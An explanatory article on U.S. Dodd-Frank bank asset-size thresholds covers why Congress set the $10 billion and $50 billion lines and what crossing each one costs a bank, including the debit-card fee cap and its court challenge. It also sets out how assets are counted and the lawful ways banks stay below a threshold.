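# Bank asset-size thresholds under the Dodd-Frank Act and how banks stayed below them

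## The $10 billion and $50 billion lines and why Congress drew them

In 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the United States Congress rewrote much of the country's financial regulation in the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act. Many of the Act's rules apply only to banks above a certain size, called a threshold, so a bank close to one has a reason to stop growing. The two most important thresholds are $10 billion in assets, where federal consumer supervision and a cap on debit-card income begin, and $50 billion, where much stricter rules for large banks originally began. In 2018 Congress raised the upper threshold, and most of the large-bank rules now start at $100 billion and tighten at $250 billion and $700 billion.

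### Banks and their supervisors

A bank's assets are what it owns, mostly loans and securities such as government bonds. Loans count as assets because borrowers owe the bank the money. Deposits are liabilities, since the bank owes them to its customers. Money that a firm invests for clients does not count toward its assets.

American banks differ enormously in size. Labonte and Perkins (2021) counted 5,050 banks at the end of 2020 in *Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service study. The median bank had about $300 million in assets, the largest had over $3 trillion, and only 151 had more than $10 billion.

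Nearly every large bank belongs to a bank holding company, which owns one or more banks and often other financial businesses. The $50 billion line applies to the holding company's total consolidated assets, meaning everything the company and its subsidiaries own.

Several federal agencies share bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises holding companies and state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. Dodd-Frank added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs.

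Congress was reacting to a series of near-collapses. In 2008 the FDIC arranged for other banks to take over Wachovia and Washington Mutual, and the government offered Citigroup and Bank of America fresh capital and guarantees on some of their assets. Officials defended such rescues by arguing that the firms were "systemically important", or "too big to fail", meaning that their collapse would have damaged the whole financial system. But rescues create moral hazard, because lenders who expect the government to step in have less reason to watch how much risk a bank is taking.

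Section 165 of the Act required the Fed to impose enhanced prudential standards on large banks, meaning stricter rules on capital, liquidity, stress testing and planning. The consumer rules responded instead to the abusive mortgage lending that preceded the crisis, which seven federal agencies had shared responsibility for preventing. The table, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (December 2017), shows the main duties as they stood before the 2018 change.

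| Starts at | Duty | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Consumer supervision | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes over from the bank's usual supervisor in checking compliance with consumer law. |
| $10 billion | Debit-card fee cap | The Fed limits the interchange fee, which a shop's bank pays the cardholder's bank on each purchase. |
| $10 billion | Company-run stress test | The bank calculates its own losses and remaining capital in an imagined recession. |
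| $10 billion | Risk committee | A publicly traded company sets up a board committee, with a risk expert on it, to oversee risk. |
| $50 billion | Fed-run stress test and capital plan | The Fed runs its own test, and can block dividends if the bank's plan leaves too little capital. |
| $50 billion | Resolution plan ("living will") | The bank explains how it could go through bankruptcy without disrupting the financial system. |
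| $50 billion | Liquidity rules | The bank holds enough easily sold assets to survive a drain on its funding. |
| $50 billion | Risk management | The bank employs a chief risk officer. |
| $50 billion | Counterparty limits | The bank caps what it stands to lose if any one outside firm defaults. |
| $50 billion | Emergency powers | Regulators can limit borrowing or force sales if the bank gravely threatens financial stability. |

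Agencies then used the $50 billion figure in their own rules, so a bank that crossed it took on duties beyond those listed in section 165. *Statement of Satish M. Kini* (2015), a bank lawyer's testimony to a House subcommittee, gives several examples, including the OCC's governance standards for large national banks and a requirement that chief executives attest to compliance with the Volcker Rule, Dodd-Frank's restriction on banks trading for their own profit.

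### Why size, and why these sizes

The simplest argument for a dollar threshold is that it leaves little dispute about which banks it covers. Banks already report their assets, so they and their supervisors can tell whether a duty applies without further analysis. Size also tends to correlate with other things regulators care about. Labonte and Perkins note that small banks trade less and rarely hold complex derivatives. They add that a test with several criteria gives a bank more things it can rearrange to pass than a test of size alone does.

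Congress set an automatic asset threshold for banks but left the new council to designate other financial firms, such as insurers, case by case. In a speech that the Federal Reserve (2011) published, Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, pointed out that the automatic threshold spared officials from having to decide whether any particular bank's failure would be dangerous enough to justify special rules. Designation required notice, a hearing and written reasons, and a firm could challenge it in court. By the end of 2017 the council had designated four firms, and three of them were no longer designated. A court had overturned MetLife's designation, and the council itself had released AIG and GE Capital. Four cases are a small sample, and only one designation ended through litigation, but a bank with $60 billion in assets had no comparable decision to challenge in court.

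None of this determines where the line should go. The case for sparing small banks rests largely on cost. Hiring one more accountant to comply with a rule is a far heavier burden for a bank with 20 employees than for a bank with whole departments of accountants. Congress usually presents such exemptions as relief for community banks, the local lenders that mainly take deposits and make loans. The Fed and the OCC both class banks as community banks up to $10 billion in assets, which matches the Act's lower threshold. But the documents that Labonte and Perkins cite for those definitions are later than the Act, so the match is only a hint about what Congress had in mind. There is also no consensus on the definition. The FDIC considers lending and geography as well as size, and its definition includes one bank with almost $23 billion in assets.

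The record of why Congress chose $50 billion is thin. In its report on the bill, *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010*, the Senate Banking Committee (2010) wrote that the standards would tighten gradually from $50 billion upwards, to avoid identifying any holding company as systemically significant. The worry was that investors would read an official list of dangerous banks as a list of banks the government would rescue. A low threshold makes the dangerous banks harder to pick out because it also covers many others. Tarullo, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, put the figure "well below the level that anyone would believe describes" a bank too big to fail, and saw that as an advantage.

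The committee also used $50 billion to decide who would supervise holding companies, and for this second use it had data. Its bill would have moved supervision of those with less than $50 billion in assets from the Fed to whichever agency already supervised their bank. Figures for the end of 2009 showed that almost all of these companies held the vast majority of their assets in the bank, which left little for a separate supervisor to examine. The full Senate then voted 90 to 9 to keep all holding companies under the Fed, according to American Banker's *Senate Votes to Preserve Fed Bank Supervisory Powers*. The vote removed the use of $50 billion for which the committee had data, but the figure remained in section 165.

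Kini later told the House that neither the text nor the legislative history clearly explained the choice, and that he knew of no economic study Congress had cited for it. The chairman of a 2015 U.S. Senate hearing complained that no legislator or regulator had properly explained it in five years. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, called the figure "a mistake" in a 2016 radio interview that Morning Consult (2016) reported. He said it should have been $125 billion or more and should have risen over time. His remarks suggest that not everyone involved had set the line low on purpose.

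### No natural place to cut

The Congressional Research Service looked for a better asset threshold in 2017 and did not find one. Four banks had more than $1.8 trillion in assets, two more had over $0.8 trillion, and no other bank reached half a trillion. Below that gap, sizes declined in small steps to $50 billion and lower, with banks just above and just below $100 billion, $150 billion, $200 billion and $225 billion as well. The banks' activities did not suggest a better line either. Among banks above $50 billion, loans made up anywhere from 6% to 73% of assets, and some banks under $100 billion looked less like traditional lenders than a few of the largest banks did.

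For the very largest banks regulators have a more elaborate tool. The Basel Committee, an international body that sets banking standards, devised a score built from 12 indicators in five equally weighted categories:

- size;
- interconnectedness, or how much the bank lends to and borrows from other financial firms;
- substitutability, or how easily others could take over services such as payments;
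- complexity;
- cross-border activity.

Each indicator measures the bank's share of a worldwide total, in hundredths of a percent, and the score is the weighted average of the indicators. A bank with 1% of every total would score 100. A bank that scores above 130 counts as a global systemically important bank and faces extra capital requirements.

At the end of 2015, banks' scores on this measure were only loosely related to their size. Capital One, with $334 billion in assets, scored 20. State Street, which was considerably smaller but held securities in custody for other institutions, scored 148. Half the banks on the list scored below 15, including every bank with under $100 billion in assets except a Deutsche Bank subsidiary. Critics of the $50 billion line could fairly cite these scores.

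The scores do seem to have a break that asset sizes lack, since Northern Trust, the next American bank below State Street, scored only 56. Any cut-off between those two would have picked out the same eight banks. But the score measures importance to the world's financial system, and section 165 is about the American one. A bank with a low total can also have a large role in a single market. Five banks with scores under 15 did at least three times the median amount of securities underwriting. Nobody can prove that a bank is systemically important until it gets into trouble, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that the score yields no uncontestable threshold either.

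Asset size is an imperfect measure of risk in other ways too. Small banks can do systemic damage if enough of them fail together, as over a thousand mostly small institutions did in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, costing taxpayers about $124 billion by one estimate. The $50 billion line also depended on how a company was organised, because it covered bank holding companies but not groups built around a savings institution, or thrift. Charles Schwab, with $184 billion in assets, was exempt for that reason. AIG, Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual would have been exempt too, had the rule existed before they failed or needed rescue.

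### What a line does to the banks beside it

Defenders of the $50 billion line replied to critics that it was never meant to be a final judgment of a bank's riskiness. Better Markets (2015), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called it only the start of the analysis, because the Fed could adjust the standards for each bank above it. Section 165, in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* (2017), supported this view by directing the Fed to avoid "sharp, discontinuous changes" in its standards as far as possible. Tarullo (2011), in *Regulating Systemically Important Financial Firms*, therefore expected the extra capital requirement at $50 billion to be very modest. He argued that systemic importance was a matter of degree and that, in theory, the requirement should rise smoothly with it.

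That works for capital requirements, which a regulator can raise a little at a time. It works less well for a living will or a chief risk officer, because a bank incurs much of the cost at once, and the burden is heaviest for the smallest banks covered. Kini explained that the Fed could vary how strictly the core duties applied but could not waive them for any holding company above $50 billion. He thought the Fed could have varied them more, since a $51 billion bank and a $249 billion bank faced largely the same rules.

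Suppose a bank with just under $10 billion in assets could earn another $1 million a year by lending another $100 million. The new loans would push it over the threshold, where regulation would cost it an extra $3 million a year. Growing would leave the bank $2 million a year worse off, so it stays below the threshold. A threshold like this, where the total cost of regulation jumps and a little growth can leave a bank worse off, is called a notch.

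Whether a bank crosses the $10 billion threshold depends on how large it would otherwise grow. Suppose crossing costs $3 million and each additional $100 million of lending earns $1 million. A bank with enough customers to reach $10.5 billion would earn $5 million from the extra lending, so it would cross. A bank that would otherwise have grown to $10.2 billion would earn only $2 million, so it would stop at the threshold. The break-even size is $10.3 billion, and a bank that would have chosen that size is the marginal bank, the largest that still finds it worthwhile to stay at the threshold. If many banks make the same calculation, there will be more banks just below $10 billion, and fewer just above it, than if sizes were spread smoothly. Economists call this bunching. The public loses the lending that the held-back banks would have done.

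In a rough count, Labonte and Perkins found that 160 banks were within 5% below one of the regulatory thresholds they studied at the end of 2020, and 128 were within 5% above. This is weak evidence about Dodd-Frank. Small banks outnumber large ones, so we would expect a few more banks below any given threshold than above it. More than half of the 160 were near a $500 million threshold unrelated to the Act, and only nine were just under $10 billion.

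A bank that turns away deposits or sells loans to stay at $9.9 billion is practicing avoidance, which means lawfully arranging its size or timing so that a duty does not apply. If it owned $10.1 billion in assets and reported $9.9 billion, that would be evasion, which is unlawful. Congress included a clause, which bankers nicknamed "Hotel California," to block one form of avoidance in advance. It stops large holding companies from leaving the $50 billion regime by selling their banks, but it applies only to companies that took rescue money in the crisis.

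## What a bank must do, and what it loses, once it crosses each line

A bank that holds itself at $9.9 billion in assets gives up profitable lending, which makes sense only if the rules that apply from $10 billion would cost it more. Part of that cost is lost income, because a cap on debit-card fees reduces what the bank earns on each debit-card purchase. The rest is spending on the staff, computer models and legal advice needed to comply with the other rules. The law professor Todd Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, counts the two separately. A bank's finance director would have to do the same, because they grow in different ways. Lost card income rises with every purchase customers make, whereas a stress-test model probably costs a $15 billion bank little more than it costs a $10 billion one.

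### The cap on debit-card fees

The cap comes from the Durbin Amendment, a part of Dodd-Frank that directed the Fed to keep interchange fees "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of a debit-card transaction. The Fed did so in 2011 through Regulation II. A bank above the $10 billion line can collect at most 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. If it meets the Fed's fraud-prevention standards, it can add 1 cent, according to Cedar News' *Court Invalidates Regulation II Debit Card Interchange Fee Cap* (2026). The cap applies based on the size of the cardholder's bank, which receives the fee. Banks below the line are exempt and can collect whatever higher fee the card network sets for them.

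On a $40 purchase, 0.05% is 2 cents, so the cap is 23 cents, or 24 cents with the fraud adjustment. The cap was about half the average fee banks had collected before, according to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. If $40 was a fairly typical purchase, the old fee on it was about 45 cents, so the bank loses roughly 21 cents on each one, even with the fraud adjustment.

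Suppose a bank has 200,000 cardholders who each make 250 such purchases a year, or 50 million in total. Those purchases bring in $22.5 million a year before the bank crosses the line and $12 million afterwards, so crossing costs it $10.5 million a year. The table repeats the calculation for a bank whose customers rarely use debit cards and for one whose customers use them twice as much.

| Debit purchases a year | Fee income below the line | Fee income above it | Yearly loss |
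|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $2.25 million | $1.2 million | $1.05 million |
| 50 million | $22.5 million | $12 million | $10.5 million |
| 100 million | $45 million | $24 million | $21 million |

More generally, if customers make N purchases a year with an average value of P dollars, and the bank used to collect an average fee of f dollars, the yearly loss is

N × (f − 0.22 − 0.0005 × P),

where 0.22 is the 21 cents plus the 1-cent adjustment. The purchase value hardly matters to what the bank may collect. With the adjustment, the cap is 22.5 cents on a $10 purchase and 27 cents on a $100 one. A bank whose customers buy coffee with their cards every morning therefore keeps much more of its income, relative to the sums they spend, than a bank whose customers use them for an occasional large purchase.

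The cap applies to all of the bank's card purchases, including those by customers it had before reaching $10 billion. A cap on only the business added after that point would make growth less profitable but would not leave the bank worse off. Because the cap covers everything, the bank with 50 million purchases loses $10.5 million when its last dollar of growth takes it to $10 billion. In the previous section's example, each extra $100 million of lending earned $1 million. At that rate, the bank would need another $1.05 billion of loans to make up the loss, and the bank with 5 million purchases would need $105 million.

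Two banks with the same total assets can therefore have very different reasons to stay below $10 billion. A bank that lends mainly to property developers and has few household accounts loses little from the cap on debit card fees, but a bank with many branches and checking accounts could lose a significant share of its profit. A $10 billion bank that earns 1% on its assets makes $100 million a year, so losing $10.5 million would cut its profit by about a tenth. A bank's card business is therefore useful, along with its balance sheet, in judging whether it is deliberately staying below $10 billion.

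A bank can recover some of the money by charging customers more for their accounts. Zywicki, who opposes the cap, writes that banks raised fees and offered less free checking, and that there is little evidence that retailers passed their savings on to shoppers. Fed economists cited by Liberty Street Economics estimate that banks with more than $10 billion in assets together lose about $10 billion a year, even after allowing for higher fees elsewhere.

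That total is a poor guide to what one bank loses by crossing, because the cap takes most of it from banks that have no prospect of getting back under $10 billion. These include JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, the largest debit-card issuers by purchase volume (Pizzolato, 2026, *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks*). Split evenly among the 151 banks that had more than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2020, the total would be about $66 million each, six times the loss of the bank with 50 million purchases.

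The revenue a bank loses to the cap is also more a transfer than a waste. When a bank loses 21 cents on a purchase, the shop's side of the transaction saves 21 cents, and shoppers may see some of it in lower prices. By contrast, the time a compliance officer spends on a report can't be used for anything else. This difference doesn't matter to a bank deciding whether to cross the threshold, since it loses the money either way. It should matter to a legislator adding up the threshold's costs, because the cap can give banks a powerful reason to stop growing even if its direct cost to the economy is very small.

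### The court challenge to the cap

Fifteen years after the Fed wrote Regulation II, the level of the cap is still disputed. The Durbin Amendment required the Fed to consider the extra cost to the cardholder's bank of authorising, clearing and settling a particular transaction, and to ignore costs that are not specific to any transaction. The Fed decided that there was a third category of costs, which were specific to a transaction but not part of the extra cost of processing it, and it allowed for some of these in the cap. Merchants have argued ever since that the law does not allow this third category and that the cap is therefore too high.

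The case that has gone furthest is that of Corner Post, a truck stop and convenience store near Watford City, North Dakota. Two trade associations filed the suit in 2021, and Corner Post joined later. Plaintiffs have six years to challenge a federal rule, and the lower courts held that this deadline had passed before the suit was filed. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the six years begin when a rule first harms the plaintiff. Because Corner Post had opened in 2018, its challenge could go ahead.

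In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota (2025) ruled for Corner Post, finding that the Fed had exceeded its authority by including the third category (Consumer Finance Monitor, *ND district court invalidates longstanding debit card interchange rule*, 2025). The judge struck down the whole rule but suspended the decision during the appeal, because otherwise there would have been no cap.

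On 26 October 2026 three judges of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for North Dakota and six other states, ruled unanimously that the Fed must rewrite the rule. According to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026), the judges objected that the cap covers expenses such as labor, technology and fraud prevention, and that it lets banks add the same charge to every transaction whatever the cost. The Fed had argued that it was following the plain language of the law, and that a fee proportional to each transaction's cost would be too complicated to put into practice. The decision does not take effect until the Fed has had a chance to appeal further, so the 2011 cap stays in place for now.

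Other courts may disagree with the North Dakota decision. A federal judge in Kentucky had already upheld the same rule when the Fed appealed that decision (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Kentucky case went to the Sixth Circuit, which was due to hear it in October 2026. Senator Durbin (2026) filed a brief there arguing that the third category contradicts the text and purpose of his amendment. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the question.

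Separately from the lawsuits, the Fed proposed cutting the 21-cent part of the cap to 14.4 cents, based on newer cost figures from large card issuers. The proposal was still pending when the ABA Banking Journal (2025) covered the North Dakota ruling. It would lower the fee on a $40 purchase to about 17 cents. Crossing the threshold would then cost the bank with 50 million purchases about $14 million a year instead of $10.5 million.

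The litigation could push the cap lower. Several banking associations told the Eighth Circuit that the district court's reading would force the Fed to set fees below most banks' transaction costs, according to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit receives amicus brief from banking trade associations on Regulation II* (2026). The associations have an interest in predicting the worst, but a formula that counts fewer costs does give a lower cap. The most the example bank could lose is the $22.5 million it earned below the line.

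Each of these changes would make crossing the $10 billion threshold more expensive for a bank with a lot of card business, even though the threshold itself would stay the same. By contrast, the North Dakota judge's decision would have eliminated the largest single cost of crossing for many banks if he had let it take effect immediately. A regulator who studies how banks behaved around the threshold in one period should therefore be careful about assuming that they would behave the same way in another.

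### Examinations, stress tests and committees at $10 billion

The cost of the other duties that begin at $10 billion is harder to estimate. The best-known is examination by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Most of the consumer laws already applied to the bank. The Truth in Lending Act, for example, which requires lenders to tell borrowers what a loan will cost, also covers small lenders. Above $10 billion, the Bureau checks whether the bank follows these laws, while the bank's usual supervisor still examines its financial health.

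Liberty Street Economics counted nineteen consumer regulations that the Bureau enforces and 924 pages in its manual for examiners. The manual's length is a crude measure of cost, since some of it covers products a given bank does not sell. Still, a bank expecting its first examination by the Bureau has good reason to review its own records beforehand. It may hire compliance staff and lawyers, and it may have to change how it stores customer complaints or tests its loan decisions for discrimination.

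Examiners may also find that the bank has been overcharging customers, in which case it must refund them. It would be odd to count these refunds as a cost of the threshold, even if a finance director reasonably budgets for them before crossing, because a bank that was already following the law would not owe them. Some banks may fear crossing $10 billion partly because rules that already applied to them would be better enforced.

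For the company-run stress test, the bank's supervisor provided a set of economic scenarios each year, including a recession, and the bank estimated its revenue, losses and capital in each. Suppose a bank has $7 billion in loans and $1 billion in capital, the money its owners would lose before depositors or other lenders lost anything. In the recession scenario, the bank loses 5% of the value of its loans, or $350 million. It earns $200 million over the same period before counting those losses, so its capital falls by $150 million to $850 million. The bank then checks whether that is still above the legal minimum.

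The arithmetic is easy, but defending the 5% loss estimate is expensive. The bank needs records of how each type of loan performed in earlier downturns and a model that connects those losses to things like unemployment and house prices. Someone who didn't build the model then has to check it. The bank also had to publish its results, so a careless estimate could embarrass it in front of investors. A bank with $10 billion in assets would probably do some of this planning even if no law required it, so only the additional work is a cost of crossing the threshold.

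The risk committee was cheap by comparison. It meant some extra directors' fees and meeting preparation, and would cost much the same for a bank with $10 billion in assets as for one with $40 billion.

In 2018, Congress raised the thresholds for the stress test and the risk committee above $10 billion. The interchange cap and the Bureau's examinations still start at $10 billion. Labonte and Perkins listed both in 2021, and Zywicki described both as current in May 2026. Labonte and Perkins also included the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own accounts. The 2010 Act applied that rule to banks of every size, and it became a $10 billion requirement when Congress exempted smaller banks in 2018. An ordinary lender that never traded for its own account has little income to lose from the rule, though it may need to document that it complies.

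Congress removed the duties whose costs were closest to fixed but kept the cap on debit card fees, which reduces a bank's income. After 2018, crossing the $10 billion line probably became much less daunting for a bank with few cardholders, but the change helped a bank with millions of card purchases much less.

### What the $50 billion line added

A bank approaching $50 billion in assets had already lost its card income at $10 billion and faced no comparable loss at the higher threshold. Instead, the enhanced prudential standards that began at $50 billion added compliance work and limited what the bank could do with its money. These limits can be costly without appearing as an expense in the accounts. The rules described below are those that applied before the 2018 change.

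The bank had to undergo the Fed's stress test in addition to running its own, and the Fed's result limited how much the bank could plan to pay shareholders. In 2017 the Fed's adverse scenario combined a severe global recession with particular stress in corporate loans and commercial property. The programme covered, or was about to cover, 39 companies, including the American subsidiaries of 12 foreign banks.

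Suppose a bank has $5 billion in capital, the Fed estimates that it would lose $2 billion in the recession, and it must have at least $2.5 billion left. That leaves $500 million to spare. If the bank had planned to pay its shareholders $600 million, it would have to cut the payment by $100 million. The shareholders still own that $100 million, since it stays in the bank, but they cannot invest it elsewhere. A cautious bank would keep extra capital beyond this, because it cannot be sure in advance what the Fed will estimate.

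This was the main way banks just above $50 billion faced stricter capital rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital reached after the crisis, had no extra requirement at that size and reserved its tougher provisions for the largest banks. How much the test affected a bank therefore depended on how much capital it already held. A bank with plenty to spare had to prepare the paperwork but could then pay the dividends it had planned.

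The liquidity rules could also reduce a bank's income, because they required it to hold easily sold assets, such as government bonds, which usually earn less than loans. For example, if a $50 billion bank had to move $2 billion from loans that earn 4%, after defaults and running costs, into bonds that earn 3%, it would lose $20 million a year. A bank that already owned the bonds would lose nothing. The requirement also grows with the bank, particularly if the bank relies on large deposits that customers could withdraw quickly.

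Preparing a living will is mostly legal work. The bank has to explain which of its subsidiaries holds which contracts and how essential services such as payments could continue during bankruptcy. The work grows with the number of subsidiaries and countries involved, so a company that is little more than a single bank can file a fairly short plan, whatever its size. About 130 banks had to file plans when the requirement began, many more than took the Fed's stress test, because the rule counted a foreign bank's worldwide assets. Foreign banks with smaller American operations could file a simpler version.

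The remaining duties would have cost most banks less. The limit on exposure to any single outside firm affects only banks that would otherwise exceed it. A bank must pay for a chief risk officer and staff, but many banks of that size would want one anyway. The emergency powers cost nothing unless regulators use them. The Fed also charged banks above the line for the expense of supervising them.

Two features of the regime made these costs harder to predict. First, the standards generally applied to the whole holding company, so a group that also owned a securities firm or a leasing business had to include those businesses in its plans and calculations. Second, the Fed still had not issued final rules for parts of the regime in December 2017, more than seven years after the Act, so a bank that crossed $50 billion in 2014 had to commit itself before it knew the full cost.

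Crossing $50 billion may have hurt a bank less than crossing $10 billion, even though it brought many more duties. A $50 billion bank that earns 1% on its assets makes $500 million a year. The $20 million in the liquidity example is 4% of that, while the bank with 50 million card purchases loses more than 10% of its profit when it crosses $10 billion. These figures are invented, and a $50 billion bank with few bonds and little spare capital could lose much more. But they suggest that the number of duties, or pages of rules, is a poor guide to how strongly banks will want to avoid a threshold.

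### Fixed costs and costs that grow

The table sorts the main duties by what they cost the bank and what makes that cost rise.

| Duty | What it costs the bank | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|
| Debit-card fee cap | Lost income | The number of card purchases |
| Consumer examinations | Staff, records and legal advice | The number of customers and range of products |
| Company-run stress test | Models, data and staff | The variety of loans, more than their total |
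| Risk committee | Directors' fees and time | Very little |
| Fed-run stress test and capital plan | Staff, and profits that must stay in the bank | The size and riskiness of the loans |
| Liquidity rules | The lower return on bonds | Funding that could leave quickly |
| Living will | Lawyers and staff | The number of subsidiaries and businesses |

A cost that grows with the bank creates a notch, just as a fixed cost does, if it applies to the whole bank as soon as the bank crosses the threshold. Let F be the fixed cost, v the cost per dollar of assets, and T the threshold. A bank below T has neither cost, and a bank with assets A above T has costs of F + vA, so the jump at the threshold is F + vT. For the bank with 50 million card purchases, the lost card income is $10.5 million, or 0.105% of its assets. With $3 million of fixed compliance costs, the jump is $13.5 million.

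The distinction between fixed compliance costs and lost card income matters more once the bank has crossed. Zywicki argues that thresholds push banks to merge because a larger bank can spread its fixed costs over more assets. Suppose the example bank merges with an identical one. The new bank has $20 billion in assets and pays the $3 million only once, but it loses $21 million in card income on 100 million purchases. Its total cost is $24 million, or 12 cents per $100 of assets, compared with 13.5 cents for a single bank that crossed alone. A saving of 1.5 cents per $100 gives the banks little reason to merge.

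If one of two banks with only 5 million purchases each crossed alone, it would pay $4.05 million, or about 4 cents per $100 of assets. Together they would pay $5.1 million, or about 2.6 cents per $100. The argument about spreading costs is therefore much stronger for banks whose costs are fixed, and those banks have less to lose by crossing the line.

When costs grow with a bank's size, the marginal bank, the largest one that still prefers to stop at the threshold, is also larger. If new loans bring no new card purchases, the example bank needs $1.35 billion of extra loans to cover its $13.5 million cost, so it breaks even at $11.35 billion. If card purchases grow with its assets, each new customer also brings less fee income than before, and the bank breaks even at about $11.5 billion.

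The $3 million is the weakest figure here. Anyone with a bank's card volumes can estimate what it will lose to the cap, but compliance spending is hard to separate from what the bank would have spent anyway. Liberty Street Economics called the cost of the $10 billion duties "nontrivial" but did not attempt a total. A bank asking for relief also has an incentive to give a high figure. Some economists therefore study how much growth banks give up to avoid regulation instead of asking them what it costs.

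## How assets are counted and how a bank can stay below the line

A bank that wants to stay under $10 billion has to know which days its assets are measured on and whether its sister companies' assets count too. The answers depend on the requirement. For consumer supervision, the Act sets the figure but doesn't specify how or when to measure it, so the agencies chose a method. The table sets out four of the tests, including the company-run stress test as the Fed wrote it in 2012, when its threshold was $10 billion. That threshold is now $250 billion, as the current text on CustomsMobile shows for state-chartered banks in the Fed's system.

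| Duty | Whose assets count | What brings a bank in | When the duty starts | What lets it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit-card fee cap | The bank and its affiliates, worldwide | $10 billion or more on 31 December | By 1 July of the next year | Less than $10 billion on a later 31 December |
| Consumer supervision | The bank alone | More than $10 billion in four quarterly reports in a row | The next quarter | $10 billion or less in four reports in a row |
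| Company-run stress test (2012 rule) | The company and its subsidiaries | An average above $10 billion over the last four reports | Autumn of the next year | Less than $10 billion in four reports in a row |
| Fed-run stress test (current rule) | The holding company and its subsidiaries | An average of $100 billion or more over the last four reports | 1 January, in the second or third calendar year after crossing | Less than $100 billion in four quarters in a row |

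The test for the card-fee cap is the simplest because it uses assets on a single day. The Federal Reserve's *Official Board Commentary on Regulation II* excludes from the count only the trust assets that a group manages for clients. Card networks need to know which banks can still collect the higher fee, so the Fed publishes lists of exempt and non-exempt banks. The lists in the Federal Reserve's *Interchange Fee Standards* (2025) are based on assets at the end of 2024.

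Crossing the $10 billion line changes who supervises a bank for consumer protection, so measuring its assets on a single day would work badly. In a joint statement, the FDIC's *Determination of Depository Institution and Credit Union Asset Size*, the agencies explained that frequent snapshots would leave banks near the line unsure who their supervisor was. They therefore required four reports in a row across the line before a bank's supervisor changes in either direction. Stress tests use average assets for a similar reason. Hou and Warusawitharana (2018) explain in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* that averaging makes the count less sensitive to ordinary swings in a bank's business.

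Banks also get time to prepare for their first stress test. The Fed originally proposed that a bank crossing $10 billion by early July should run the test that same autumn, but banks objected that they could not hire staff and build models so quickly. The Fed's *Annual Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Banking Organizations* (2012) gave them until the autumn of the following year.

The delay is longer for the Fed-run test. Under the eCFR's *Supervisory Stress Test Requirements for Certain U.S. Banking Organizations*, a holding company whose average assets reached $100 billion in September 2022 had to comply from January 2024, while one that reached that level in December 2022 had until January 2025. The Fed normally tests companies in its lowest large-bank category only in even-numbered years, so crossing three months later could postpone the first test from 2024 to 2026. Silicon Valley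 Bank failed in March 2023 without having taken the Fed's test.

### One bank under three counting rules

Suppose a bank has no affiliates, so its own assets and its group's assets are the same. Its last three quarterly reports before Year 1 showed assets of $9.0 billion, $9.2 billion and $9.4 billion. The table shows how the $10 billion rules, including the 2012 stress-test rule, apply to it over three years.

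| Quarter end | Assets ($bn) | Four-quarter average ($bn) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, March | 9.8 | 9.35 | Nothing |
| Year 1, June | 10.3 | 9.68 | Nothing |
| Year 1, September | 10.4 | 9.98 | Nothing |
| Year 1, December | 9.9 | 10.10 | The average passes $10 billion, so a stress test is due next autumn. The bank keeps its full card fees for Year 2. |
| Year 2, March | 10.2 | 10.20 | First report in a new run above $10 billion |
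| Year 2, June | 10.3 | 10.20 | Second report in the run |
| Year 2, September | 10.4 | 10.20 | Third report in the run. The first stress test begins this autumn. |
| Year 2, December | 10.5 | 10.35 | Fourth report in the run. Consumer supervision starts on 1 January, and the card-fee cap on 1 July. |
| Year 3, March | 9.9 | 10.28 | First report back below $10 billion |
| Year 3, June | 9.8 | 10.15 | The cap starts the next day |
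| Year 3, September | 9.8 | 10.00 | Third report below |
| Year 3, December | 9.7 | 9.80 | Fourth report below. The bank leaves all three regimes. |

In Year 2 the bank reports more than $10 billion every quarter but still collects full card fees, because it had $9.9 billion on the last day of Year 1. In Year 3 the cap applies from July to December, although the bank reports less than $10 billion throughout the year. For the bank in the earlier examples, with 50 million card purchases a year, those six months would cost about $5.25 million.

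The bank could have avoided that loss by reporting assets of $9.9 billion instead of $10.5 billion on just the last day of Year 2. That report would also have ended its run of quarters above $10 billion after three, so consumer supervision would not have started.

### Lawful ways to stay below

Zywicki writes that banks near a threshold slow their growth and restructure their balance sheets. How often they do so is harder to establish, but an example can show the arithmetic of each method. Suppose a bank would otherwise have $10.3 billion in assets and wants to report $9.9 billion, so it has to shed $400 million. As in the earlier examples, each $100 million in assets earns the bank $1 million a year.

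The bank could cut the rate on its savings accounts. Some customers would then take their money elsewhere, and the bank would pay them out of cash or maturing loans. It would give up $4 million a year in profit, less whatever it saves on interest to the customers who stay. But the bank can't choose who leaves, and some may take their borrowing and debit cards with them.

Selling loans gives the bank more control. To shrink, it has to use the cash from the sale to repay its own borrowing or pay out deposits, because the sale alone only swaps a loan for an equal amount of cash. The bank may be able to keep collecting the loan payments for the buyer, and a 0.25% fee for doing so would recover $1 million of the $4 million.

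Selling bonds works the same way but can cost much more after interest rates rise, because older bonds then sell for less than the bank paid. Bonds bought for $400 million might sell for $380 million. The bonds lost value when rates rose, but selling them forces the bank to count the loss against its profit. Few banks would record a $20 million loss to avoid a $10.5 million one unless they expected to stay below the line for several years.

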